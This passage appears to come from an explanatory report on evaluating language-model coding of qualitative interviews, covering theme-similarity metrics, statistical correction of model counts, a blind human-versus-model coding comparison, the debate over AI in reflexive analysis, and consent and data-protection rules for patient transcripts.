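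Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, compared human and Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyses of interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant that offered disability support. One student worried that robots might have hidden "sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher's code was "concern over ableism and other biases", and Claude's was "concern about AI bias and discrimination". These two codes had the highest similarity of any pair, at 0.639, even though Claude's left out "ableism", the only word specifically about disability.

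A low score can be just as misleading. The least similar pair of codes, at 0.042, was for a student's comment that the assistant was encouraging, soothed anxiety somewhat and broke the options down. The researcher coded this "breaks it down" and Claude coded it "robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety". Markelius and colleagues rate Claude's code poorly for picking out one element of the passage, but the researcher's code also picks out one element, and the student mentioned both.

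Markelius and colleagues also used adjusted mutual information, which measures how closely the two analyses match in which passages they group together, regardless of what the groups are called. It runs from about 0 for chance agreement to 1 for identical grouping. The themes scored 0.231, so the model's grouping was clearly not random, but it was far from the researcher's. For instance, the researcher's theme of power dynamics was spread fairly evenly over three of Claude's themes.

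Many studies set a cosine similarity threshold to decide whether two themes match. Raza and colleagues counted two themes as similar above 0.82 with one embedding model, 0.62 with another and 0.56 with a third. A score of 0.7 would therefore count as a match in some papers but not in others, and Yi and colleagues give this as one reason why results from different studies are hard to compare.

The thresholds for counting two themes as similar were also generous. Raza and colleagues report scores for the 12 human themes, apparently from comparing the set with itself. Depending on the embedding, 49% to 58% of all pairs counted as similar. Only 8% of the pairs would be a theme matched with itself, so the software often counted themes as similar when the researchers had deliberately kept them separate. A model theme can therefore easily "match" a human one just because both are about the same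 families.

The GPT-4o mini variant in which the model criticised and redid its themes got the top ratings for specificity and for similarity to the human themes from the expert who had worked on the original analysis. However, it had a lower share of similar pairs than the simplest GPT-4o mini variant under all three embeddings.

Themes also rarely match one to one. *Auto-TA* (2025) finds the closest model theme for each human theme and averages those scores, then does the same for each model theme. It needs both averages because the first doesn't penalize a model for adding irrelevant themes and the second doesn't penalize it for leaving themes out. Even with both, one vague theme can be the closest match for several specific ones.

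Yi and colleagues propose pairing human themes with model themes so that each theme has at most one partner and the total similarity is as high as possible. They would then report the share of human themes with a good match, the share of model themes with none, and how much the model's themes repeat each other. This is a clear improvement, but it still relies on embeddings. The similarity score helps find likely pairs quickly, and someone then has to read each pair, with the passages behind both themes, to see whether they make the same claim.

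### Correcting a model's count

Some studies also report how common a theme is, and a model that misses passages will usually get this wrong. In the worked example, the panel applied codes in 7.8% of decisions and the model in 4.2%. If experts code a random sample, though, the team can estimate the model's error and correct for it.

Suppose a health service has 2,200 interviews with heart failure patients, and a model codes them all for "skips pills on purpose". Experts code 200 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the model's answers:

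| | Experts: yes | Experts: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Model: no | 22 | 140 | 162 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

In the sample, the experts find the code in 27% of interviews and the model in 19%, so the model's figure is 8 points too low. In the other 2,000 interviews, the model finds it in 18%. The corrected share is 18% plus 8 points, or 26%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that this kind of correction works without any assumptions about the model, and give a 95% interval for it:

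corrected share ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model − expert) ÷ n + variance of model ÷ N)

Here *n* is the 200 interviews the experts coded and *N* is the other 2,000. The corrected interval runs from about 21% to 31%. The model's count alone would give a much narrower interval, 16% to 20%, but it is probably wrong. The experts' 200 interviews alone would give 21% to 33%. Without the model, the experts would have had to code about 266 interviews to match the corrected interval, so using the model saved them from coding about 66 more.

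The saving depends on how closely the model follows the experts, and high percentage agreement doesn't guarantee a saving. The model in the first worked example has 93% agreement and an AC1 of 0.92, but the difference between its coding and the experts' varies as much as the experts' coding does. The corrected interval would therefore be no narrower than one from the experts' sample alone, and with a worse model it would be wider. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the method to the quality of the model's answers.

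Researchers often want to compare groups as well, such as whether patients who need an interpreter skip more pills. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show how badly uncorrected labels can do here. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives each document a corrected value:

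corrected value = prediction + (R ÷ π) × (expert's label − prediction)

*R* is 1 if an expert coded the document and 0 if not, and *π* is the document's chance of going to an expert. The prediction comes from a statistical model that uses the language model's label and other details of the document. If one document in 10 goes to an expert, each correction counts 10 times, because it represents the checked document and nine that nobody checked. The team can send experts a larger share of the documents from some groups, such as patients with interpreters, as long as every document has a known, nonzero chance of being sent.

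Mina and Joe's review nearly meets these conditions. They look at all 150 passages on which the models disagree and a random 60 of the other 570, so each passage in the random sample represents 9.5 passages. If the models missed a code in three of the 60, the estimated total for that code should rise by 28 or 29, not by three. But Mina and Joe would have to code the passages before seeing the models' answers, or the correction would be too small. Reviewing only the disagreements would not work, because the other 570 passages would have no chance of selection.

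Both methods treat the expert's label as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this assumption for teams in which ordinary coders label the sample and a senior expert settles only some of the cases. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model. The expert has to review some cases on which the coders agreed, because coders can agree and still be wrong. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the coders' labels contained useful information.

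These corrections suit large collections of interviews or survey comments much better than a typical interview study. In the invented study, the team codes 12 interviews by hand and leaves 18 to the models. Even if the team had chosen the 12 at random and the models made errors at the same rates as in the 200-interview sample, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, slightly wider than if the team used the 12 alone. Interview studies also tend to choose patients for the variety of their experiences, so even a precise percentage would describe the people interviewed, not heart failure patients in general.

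## Whether expert judgement is the right standard for a theme

Nearly every study that compares a model with people treats the experts' coding as the right answer. This assumes that the experts agree with each other, are right, and offer a useful interpretation. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose the senior analyst and the pharmacist in the invented heart failure study both code "I leave out the water pill" as "poor adherence". The code is right in a narrow sense, because the patient doesn't take every pill, but it isn't useful, because it doesn't tell the hospital why the patient leaves that pill out.

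| Claim | How to test it | Why the test may not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts agree | Have them code the same passages separately | They may share a blind spot |
| The experts are right | Ask the patient, or check pharmacy records | Many themes aren't facts that a record can confirm |
| The interpretation is useful | Change the service and see whether patients do better | The change may fail for other reasons |

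Most comparisons test only agreement, because that just takes a second coder. A few also test whether a model's analysis adds anything. In *Using large language models for narrative analysis*, Claude and GPT-o1 each analysed 138 stories using the same steps as the human researchers. The researchers found both analyses credible and thought they added insights to the human one. This comes closer to testing usefulness, although an insight that interests a researcher may not help a patient.

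### Two good themes from one passage

The patient mentioned leaving out the water pill when there is a bus to catch. The senior analyst might put this remark under the theme "patients skip the pills that disrupt their day". The pharmacist might prefer "patients decide for themselves which pills can wait", because this patient chooses one pill to leave out, and only on certain days. The analyst's theme suggests moving the water pill to another time of day. The pharmacist's suggests teaching patients which pills they can safely delay.

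Both themes fit the passage, and the hospital could act on both. "Patients forget their pills" doesn't fit, because the patient remembers the water pill and leaves it out on purpose. The team can therefore use the transcript to rule out some themes, but not to identify a single best one. If they use the analyst's theme as the reference and a model produces the pharmacist's, they may count a good theme as a miss.

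### A blind comparison of people and models

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had an outside expert judge coding by people and models without knowing which was which. Three trained people and five models coded 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI system for schools between June 2025 and June 2026. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "grading" and "unit planning", and a message could get several of them or none. The models used one shared prompt and definitions that the human coders had written.

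The overlap between pairs of people, measured by Jaccard similarity, averaged 0.52 on the roughly 285 messages that all three had coded. The overlap between people and models averaged only 0.30, so the models were clearly worse by the usual standard.

The expert, who had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, then compared 855 pairs of code lists. Both lists in a pair were for the same message and appeared in random order. The expert could prefer either list, accept both or reject both. In 555 pairs, one list came from a person and the other from a model; most of the rest compared two models or two people. The expert preferred one list in 515 of those 555 pairs, choosing the person's 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times.

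The 95% interval for the people's share runs from 47% to 56%, so the expert may have had a slight preference for either side. The results for each model were:

| Model | Overlap with people | Share of decisive comparisons won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

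The expert preferred people's work to GPT-4o's and Haiku's significantly more often than chance would explain, so the choices weren't just guesses, even though guessing would also have produced an even split overall.

The even split also depends on which models were in the test. Opus, Gemini Flash and GPT-5.5 together won 171 of their 310 comparisons with people (55%), while GPT-4o and Haiku won 79 of 205 (39%). Haiku is a lightweight model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-4o gave no codes to 41% of the messages, compared with 2% for people, and these empty lists probably lost most of their comparisons.

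Overlap was therefore more informative than the paper's title suggests. The two models with the lowest overlap were also the two the expert liked least, although overlap was misleading about how the better models compared with people.

To rank all eight coders, Liu and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each coder a score based on its wins and losses. The scores then predict any comparison:

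chance that the expert prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Opus scored 0.351 and the best human coder 0.288, so the expert would prefer Opus about 52% of the time, nearly a tie. GPT-4o scored −0.524, so the expert would prefer Opus to GPT-4o about 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash ranked above the other two human coders. A team that replaces a person with a model could get slightly better or much worse coding, depending on the model.

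### Where the coders agreed and the expert didn't

Some codes appeared in only one list of a pair. For each code, Liu and colleagues calculated how often the expert endorsed it when only a person had applied it, and how often when only a model had.

The human coders overlapped fairly well (0.48) on a code for skills in English language arts. But the expert endorsed only 30% of the cases where a person alone had applied the code, compared with 61% of those where a model alone had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared an overly narrow reading of the code. If so, a study that used the coders' agreement as its standard would have counted correct coding by the models as errors.

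Before coding, the three coders held three rounds of discussion and recorded how to handle borderline messages. Neither the expert nor the models took part, which may also explain why they read the definitions more broadly. If so, the coders were following a rule, and whether it was a good rule depends on the research question.

### Dividing the codes between people and models

Liu and colleagues use overlap and the expert's preferences together to decide who should apply each code:

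| Category | Number of codes | Evidence | Who should code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable | 6 | High overlap, and the expert liked the models' use of the code at least as much as people's | The model, with little or light review |
| Model-assisted | 16 | Moderate overlap, and the expert found the models' use adequate | The model when its confidence is high, otherwise a person |
| Model-preferred | 12 | Low overlap, but the expert preferred the models' use | The model |
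| Human-required | 15 | The expert endorsed people's use two to five times as often | A person |

The code "Grading" is automatable because teachers usually mention grading outright. A code for inquiry and deep questions is model-preferred, since the expert endorsed 65% of the models' contested uses and 23% of people's. "Tiered scaffolding" (giving pupils different levels of support) is human-required, since the expert endorsed 27% of the models' contested uses and 86% of people's. Human-required codes depend on an aim that the teacher implied without stating. This is consistent with the trouble models have with implied meaning in patient interviews.

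The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for individual codes. At least half the codes had 18 or fewer contested pairs. Even if a model had applied the code in all 18, an endorsement rate of 61% would have a 95% interval from about 36% to 83%. "Unit planning" counts as automatable, but the expert saw only three contested cases in which a person had applied it. The paper also puts this code's overlap between 0.20 and 0.40 in one place and above 0.40 in another. Another 23 codes aren't in any category.

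Because there were many codes and few judgements on each, some codes will have been put in the model-preferred or human-required category by chance. A team would need to test whether the categories hold on new messages before relying on them.

A study of 30 patient interviews is too small to divide its codes in this way. If the pharmacist judged 100 pairs of code lists, the margin of error on the overall preference would be about 10 percentage points. That might be precise enough to reject a poor model, but the judgements would show very little about any single code.

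### How far to trust a model's confidence

The models also gave a confidence score for each code they applied. People had applied the same code 66% of the time when the score was at least 0.9 and 29% of the time when it was below 0.7.

The confidence ratings were much more informative for some models than for others. For Opus, agreement with people rose steadily from 17% in the lowest confidence band to 83% in the highest. Gemini Flash rarely gave a rating below 0.7, and its agreement hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.9. GPT-4o never gave a rating above 0.9, although its agreement rose from 27% to 64% as its confidence increased. A rule that sent every code rated below 0.9 to a person would therefore work as a filter with Opus, but would send every GPT-4o code for review.

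The paper warns against treating agreement as quality but, oddly, checks the confidence ratings against the human coders and not against the blind expert. A model might give high confidence ratings mainly to codes that everyone finds obvious. Liu and colleagues do recommend that, before using confidence to decide what to review, teams check whether people endorse high-confidence codes more often.

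Confidence ratings also can't help with codes that a model leaves out. Of the codes that people had applied, 32% were missed by all five models, so a reviewer who checked only low-confidence codes would never see them.

All these results come from messages that teachers typed to a machine. Each model read one message at a time, but the meaning of a sentence in a patient interview may depend on something the patient said half an hour earlier. The study also used only one expert, and Liu and colleagues accept that another might have sided with the human coders. This could easily happen, since the specialists in Nakamura and colleagues' study often disagreed about difficult texts. Two of the seven authors work at Colleague AI, which may give them a commercial interest in the result.

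Even so, a blind comparison would be worth trying with patient interviews. It treats people and models equally, and it can reveal a good code that the original coders missed. The team should use at least two judges to see how much the result depends on who is judging.

### The case against AI in reflexive analysis

Even blind comparison depends on the assumption that one list of codes can be better than another, which researchers who use reflexive thematic analysis often reject. Braun and Clarke, quoted by the university-teaching blogger Glessmer (2026), dismiss "the notion that coding can ever be accurate".

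Braun and Clarke also co-wrote an open letter with Tanisha Jowsey, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine, setting out the position of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. In the letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), they oppose any use of generative AI in reflexive approaches, on the grounds that models can't make meaning, that this research should remain human, and that the technology causes too much social and environmental harm.

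### Whether a model can make meaning

The argument about meaning has four steps:

1. Reflexive analysis consists of making meaning, and it needs a researcher who can examine how their own position and experience shape what they find.
2. A language model predicts text from statistical patterns and doesn't understand what the text means.
3. A model therefore can't do reflexive analysis.
4. Researchers therefore shouldn't use one in any phase of the analysis, including initial coding.

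*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* challenges the focus on understanding, since nobody can directly observe another person's understanding either. It proposes asking instead whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human one. But signatories who don't accept that standard have no reason to change their minds if the analysis meets it.

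Jowsey and another team gave Microsoft's Copilot five sets of interviews in September 2024. For a study of parents and the practitioners who worked with them, Copilot produced no themes about the practitioners and fabricated seven of its eight quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* reports a test that split the work into smaller steps, in which GPT-4o quoted the same interviews accurately. This shows that Copilot's failures were due in large part to the set-up, but neither result shows whether a model can make meaning.

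Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, contest the second step on different grounds. They point out that "generative AI" covers many different models, some of which researchers can run and adjust themselves. They also argue that taking account of context makes these models suitable for qualitative work. The models do take account of the words in the transcript, but a researcher may also know things that aren't in it.

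The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth. A dictionary doesn't understand the interviews either, but a researcher can use one and still do the interpreting. To rule out all use of a model, Jowsey and colleagues also need to show that using one interferes with the researcher's own work.

Several replies to the letter focus on this point. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh (2026) shares its concerns about meaning and reflexivity but doesn't think they justify a complete ban. She distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people, and wants the debate to focus on who has authority over the interpretation. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can support reflexive analysis under close human control, and compare it with the software that researchers already use to organise their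 codes. The comparison is limited because that software has mostly stored and sorted codes that people wrote, while a language model suggests new ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using a model to propose other readings of a passage or to look for cases that don't fit a theme. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, gives a good example from a study of 371 classroom discussions. An AI system counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, although the human analysts had dismissed it. The disagreement made the researchers reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so he stands to gain if researchers accept it.

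In experiments on anchoring, both crowdworkers and policy experts moved towards GPT-4's answers when shown those answers first, so there is good reason to worry that a model that codes first will shape the researcher's interpretation. The worry is much weaker if the researcher codes first and then asks the model for objections. The evidence supports caution about letting a model do the initial coding, but not a ban on every use of models in the analysis.

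### Whether the work should stay human

The second argument is about values. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) summarises it as the view that qualitative research is something people do, with or about other people, to understand them and their social lives.

A better model wouldn't refute the view that a person should do the work of understanding what a patient went through, because someone could hold that view and still accept that a model's themes are excellent. Greenhalgh's distinction offers a possible compromise, because a person who leads the analysis and uses a model for part of it is still doing that work. How much of the analysis the person can hand over before this stops being true is a matter of judgement.

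Karhu and colleagues also favour keeping people involved because they think researchers are very unlikely to learn as much from a model's output as from the interviews themselves. In the invented heart failure study, Mina will probably understand the patients better after checking 30 transcripts against the recordings than after reading a list of themes.

### Social and environmental harm

The third argument is that AI companies damage the environment and exploit their workers in the Global South, including people who filter out toxic content. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, Jowsey and colleagues describe this point as "more concerned with ethical objections" but see it as connected to the other two. The connection is sensible, since harm is harder to justify if the tool can't do the job.

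Unlike the argument about meaning, this one applies equally to a model that counts side effects or summarises emails. Its strength depends on how much harm a particular study adds and what patients gain from it. If a model helps a hospital fix a dangerous problem months earlier, that benefit should be weighed against the harm.

Greenhalgh accepts the environmental concern and proposes dealing with such harms through governance. Karhu and colleagues make a similar point about labour, citing the view that individual researchers can't be left to resist exploitation alone when a few large companies control the technology. Running an open model on a hospital's own computers would give the team more control but wouldn't undo the harm involved in training the model.

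### What this means for deductive coding

The letter is about reflexive approaches, so it doesn't directly cover teams that apply a fixed list of codes. Karhu and colleagues call studies that treat coding as measurement "small-q" and those that treat it as interpretation "Big Q". They think AI can be useful in small-q work, but advise against using it for Big Q analysis unless the researcher is an expert in qualitative methods, the philosophy of science and AI.

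The argument about meaning is much weaker for deductive coding, because people have already decided what the codes mean. If the code is "mentions a water pill", it hardly matters whether the model understands illness as long as it finds the right passages. The arguments about human practice and social harm don't depend on the type of coding, so someone who accepts either might also object to a model doing deductive coding.

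Deductive coding involves some interpretation. "By the end I don't want my breakfast" could count as a side effect, pill burden or both, depending on whether the pills make the patient feel sick or just fed up. Liu and colleagues' coders had an agreed codebook and three rounds of practice, but their overlap was only 0.52. A team can reasonably ask for high agreement on "mentions a water pill", but should expect less on codes like "pill burden".

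Karhu and colleagues go too far when they suggest that small-q researchers might leave people out of the analysis altogether if several models agree closely enough. Models can make the same mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' study, even when all five models chose a code, people had applied the same code only 63% of the time. The people weren't always right either, but agreement among models is not enough to show that a code is correct.

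A team should decide which kind of study it is doing before it chooses how to check the model. If it claims to be doing reflexive thematic analysis, a kappa score, high or low, isn't evidence of how well the model did. Critics of AI who reject agreement as a standard can't consistently use poor agreement against a model. Fabricated quotations are errors whichever kind of study the team is doing.

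Karhu and colleagues also worry that researchers will do more small-q studies simply because AI makes them faster. Hospitals could then get many more counts of known problems and fewer unexpected findings, such as the link between a water pill and a bus.

### Patients as judges of themes about them

Patients can answer some questions about a theme that experts can't. In participant checking, also called member checking, researchers show their findings to the people they interviewed and ask for comments.

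*Dialoguing with algorithms* studied how older adults with several illnesses use generative AI for health decisions. Over two rounds, the researchers gave summaries of the themes to two participants who had used AI in very different ways, and asked whether the summaries matched their experience, what was missing and what was wrong. The researchers then used the answers to revise the subthemes.

*Communicating unexpected news to pregnant people living with mental health conditions*, an interview study of healthcare professionals, deliberately omitted participant checking. One researcher did all the coding, and the team considered both participant checking and multiple independent coders incompatible with reflexive thematic analysis. The team did include a member of the public with long experience of antenatal counselling in its discussions of the themes.

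Both studies used reflexive thematic analysis but came to opposite conclusions about participant checking. Much depends on what the checking is for. Asking participants to certify that a theme is correct doesn't fit an approach that denies there is one correct reading, but researchers can still ask them what the analysis overlooked. That is more like continuing the interview, and seems compatible with either approach.

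Researchers have described participant checking much more often than they have tested whether it improves themes, and a revised theme isn't necessarily a better one. *Dialoguing with algorithms* reports that the two participants' feedback effectively tempered the team's bias, but two people could have caught only some of the problems.

A patient's answer deserves more weight on some questions than on others. The heart failure patient is the best judge of whether they forgot the water pill or skipped it on purpose, and can say whether taking it in the evening would help. They can't say whether the other 29 patients do the same, because they haven't read those interviews. A patient might also reject a fair theme because it is embarrassing, or accept a poor one out of politeness.

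Patients sometimes recognise a good interpretation they wouldn't have come up with themselves, as the participant in the chronic pain study did with the researcher's account. A team that kept only what patients had already worked out would lose findings like these.

Participant checking is a weak test of generic themes. Almost any heart failure patient would accept "patients face challenges with medication", so their approval reveals very little about the quality of the analysis. The team could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by showing patients two specific themes, one from a person and one from a model, without saying which is which. Patients should also be able to reject both. This patient could easily choose between "patients forget their pills" and "patients skip the pills that disrupt their day". They might well accept both the analyst's theme and the pharmacist's, which would be a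 good reason to report both. Nobody appears to have tested this method with patients.

By the time the themes are ready, some patients with heart failure may be too ill to comment on them or may have died, and those who reply may be the ones who cope best with their pills. Researchers who reanalyse someone else's interviews often can't contact the participants.

Interviewers can avoid part of this problem by checking their understanding during the interview. If the interviewer had asked, "So you remember the water pill, but you leave it out when you're getting the bus?", the patient could have confirmed or corrected it. The answer would be in the transcript for the people and the model to read, although the team would still have to work out whether other patients do the same.

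## What patients must be told and asked

The heart failure patient has to agree to be interviewed, and might be happy to tell Mina about the water pill but not want an AI company to receive a copy of what they said. A patient who objects to the model can still take part if the team asks permission to use it, but has to refuse the whole interview if the team only tells patients that it will use one. The rules mostly require researchers to tell patients about a model, and seldom require them to offer an interview without one.

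### Five separate permissions

| Permission | What changes for the patient |
|---|---|
| Interview | A researcher hears their story and takes notes |
| Recording | A lasting copy exists, in their own voice |
| Processing by a model | Software interprets what they said, and an outside company may receive it |
| Later reuse | Other researchers may use it for questions nobody has thought of yet |
| Model training | It may help to improve a product, and nobody can easily undo that |

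Consent to one of these does not necessarily cover the next, because each adds a new recipient, purpose or risk. A patient might agree to be recorded so that Mina can check her notes, without expecting software to interpret the recording.

Patients could easily confuse processing with training. A model doesn't change when it codes a transcript. In training, a company uses the text to adjust the model. A patient who refuses AI because they expect it to learn from their story might accept it once they know it won't.

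A team could reasonably require patients to consent to recording, since it can't check quotations without a recording. Consent to reuse and training should be optional because the study doesn't need either.

Whether to let patients refuse processing by a model is harder to decide, but refusals may add less work than researchers expect. In the invented study, the team codes eight of the 30 transcripts entirely by hand to write the codebook, so up to eight patients could refuse the model with little extra work. Joe would have to keep their words out of the prompt. The team would also need to watch for a skewed codebook, since patients who refuse AI may also share other traits, such as a distrust of hospitals.

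### Consent to take part and consent as a legal basis

In Europe, "consent" can refer to the ethical requirement that people agree before researchers study them, or to a legal basis for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An organisation must have a legal basis, but that basis doesn't have to be consent. A public hospital can often rely on carrying out a task in the public interest instead. Using health information also requires a specific exemption, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research.

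The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, separates the two meanings of consent in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026). A hospital could therefore ask the heart failure patient to agree to the interview for ethical reasons, while relying on public interest as its legal basis for processing the transcript. The hospital can put both kinds of consent on one form if patients can clearly tell them apart.

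The legal basis matters most when a patient changes their mind. If the basis is consent and the patient withdraws it, the hospital must stop using the data, then delete or anonymise it unless another legal basis justifies keeping it. If the basis is public interest, the patient can object, but the hospital may refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB adds that researchers who offer consent as an extra safeguard must keep to what the patient agreed to, whatever their legal basis. A hospital that lets patients refuse AI analysis must therefore honour their answers.

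Being ill doesn't by itself stop someone from consenting freely, but researchers shouldn't rely on the consent of a patient whose illness severely affects their capacity to give it. A hospital also can't make treatment conditional on consent to unrelated research.

The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, have no similar list of legal bases. They cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and generally require informed consent and approval by an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB).

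### A new study

The Common Rule's section on consent, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), doesn't mention AI. It requires researchers to describe the study's procedures and how far they will keep records confidential. They must also give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part.

Whether patients should be told about the model depends on whether a reasonable person would want to know. Consent forms rarely mention the spreadsheet or software in which researchers organise their codes, but a model also interprets what a patient said and may send it to another company. The case for telling patients is very strong if the transcript leaves the hospital. It is weaker if the model runs on the hospital's own computers, but even then a sentence on the form takes almost no effort to add.

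If the study collects identifiable information, the consent form must also say whether the researchers might remove identifiers and share the information for future studies without asking the patient again. An IRB can waive consent for some low-risk research, but only if the team couldn't practicably do the study otherwise. A team that plans to interview a patient for 45 minutes will struggle to show this, because it could ask for consent before the interview.

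Under the GDPR, researchers must inform patients when they collect the data. In the EDPB's example of an interview study, the researchers explain the main points aloud before starting and offer the details on a webpage or by phone. They should tell patients how long the team will keep their data, how identifiable it will be and who will receive it, including any outside AI company.

Researchers shouldn't let patients believe their data will be anonymous if the team will only replace names with codes and keep the key. This is pseudonymisation, and the GDPR still applies to pseudonymised data.

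A model's output can be personal data. In an example from the EDPB, a researcher diagnoses a psychological condition from information a participant provided. The diagnosis is new personal data, and the duty to inform covers it. The code "skips pills on purpose" seems similar when it is attached to an identifiable patient. A form that describes only the recording may therefore omit what the patient should know about such codes.

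### Transcripts from before language models

Suppose the hospital interviewed 40 other heart failure patients in 2019. They signed a form that promised only the research team would read their interviews. The hospital now wants a model to code those interviews.

Under the Common Rule, what patients must be told and asked depends partly on whether the AI-assisted analysis belongs to the original study. If it does, adding a model changes the study's procedures, so the IRB has to approve the change. If the original study has closed, the new analysis is secondary research, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes as reusing identifiable information collected for another purpose.

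Some secondary research doesn't need consent under the regulation reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*. One exemption applies if researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the patients, don't contact them and don't re-identify them. Another covers certain uses of health information that US health privacy law already regulates.

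A team that relies on that exemption may not contact the patients, so it can't ask them how they feel about the model or check its themes with them.

Without an exemption, the team needs new consent or a waiver. A waiver has several conditions, including that the research poses minimal risk, that it doesn't harm patients' rights or welfare, and that asking for consent is impracticable. The last condition would be hard to claim if the hospital still has addresses for most of the 40 patients. An IRB also can't waive consent for anyone who has refused broad consent, a general permission to store identifiable information and reuse it in research.

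Sending the interviews to an AI company would break the promise on the 2019 form, even if an exemption removed the Common Rule's consent requirement. The hospital would come closer to keeping the promise if it ran a model on its own computers, though some patients might still feel misled.

The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data, so the hospital doesn't have to show that it is. But the hospital still needs a legal basis and an exemption from the ban on processing health data. If it relied in 2019 on consent too narrow to cover the new analysis, it must ask patients again or find another basis.

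The hospital must also tell the patients beforehand if the change makes what it told them in 2019 out of date. The EDPB's examples include unexpected new partners, particularly outside Europe, and greater risk from a change in scientific methods or from "novel or untested technology". The EDPB links this duty to what patients could reasonably expect, and few people interviewed in 2019 could have expected a language model to code their words, even if language models are arguably no longer novel.

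If the hospital has lost touch with some patients, it should make reasonable efforts to find them. If it can't, it can put notices in clinics, on its website or through patient organisations. A university that received the transcripts from the hospital could skip individual letters if sending them would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB mentions large registries and data more than 10 years old, but a set of 40 interviews from 2019 is small and more recent.

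Some of the 40 patients will have died. The Common Rule and the GDPR protect living people, but a dead patient's transcript may still describe a living relative, such as the invented patient's wife in the care home. Researchers should consider the effects on relatives too.

### Transcripts that a team calls anonymous

UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information by interacting with them and studies it, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. A team that interviews patients is therefore studying human subjects even if it never writes down a name.

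The Common Rule doesn't cover a second team that receives only transcripts from which nobody could readily identify the patients, so it doesn't require that team to obtain consent. But the rule does cover research that generates identifiable private information, which could matter if the team uses a language model. Lehigh University warns its researchers that AI may infer personal information from de-identified data. If a model's output identified a patient, the second team might have generated identifiable information and be covered by the rule.

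In Europe, whether a transcript is anonymous can depend on who holds it. Data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A hospital that keeps a list linking transcripts to names still holds personal data. A university without the list might hold anonymous data, but only if it has no realistic way to work out who the patients are.

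Removing the names doesn't settle that question, because an acquaintance could recognise the invented patient from the fourteen pills and the bus to the care home. Another law firm, Van Bael & Bellis, notes in *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) that organisations should reassess anonymised data from time to time because AI is making re-identification easier. The hospital also needs a legal basis for the anonymising itself, because it is still handling personal data until it finishes.

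The law may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. But Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, concerns a proposed definition of scientific research that was still under negotiation. That definition will help decide which studies can use the special rules for research.

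A patient may also object to a use that could never identify them. Someone who gave an interview to improve heart failure care might not want it used to train a commercial product. These laws give the patient no say in that once the transcript is truly anonymous, so the team should ask about training before anonymizing it.

### What universities require

American universities have begun to issue their own guidance, but it differs on how much researchers have to do. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* and San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* require researchers to tell participants about AI, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Researcher Responsibilities* (2026) directs them to. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' FAQ, *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), and guidance from Teachers College, Columbia University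 mostly say what researchers "should" do. Rutgers' consent guide, *AI in Human Subjects Research* (November 2025), offers wording that researchers can adapt.

| University | Strength | What patients should hear about |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Must, though a protocol can justify not telling them | How the study uses AI, and the risks |
| San Diego State University | Must | How the study will use AI |
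| University of Pennsylvania | Instruction, unless the IRB has waived consent | The AI, its risks and limits, and whether they can decline |
| Teachers College, Columbia University | Should | Automated transcription and AI-assisted coding |
| UCCS | Should, in certain cases | The tool, its role, privacy risks and any training use |
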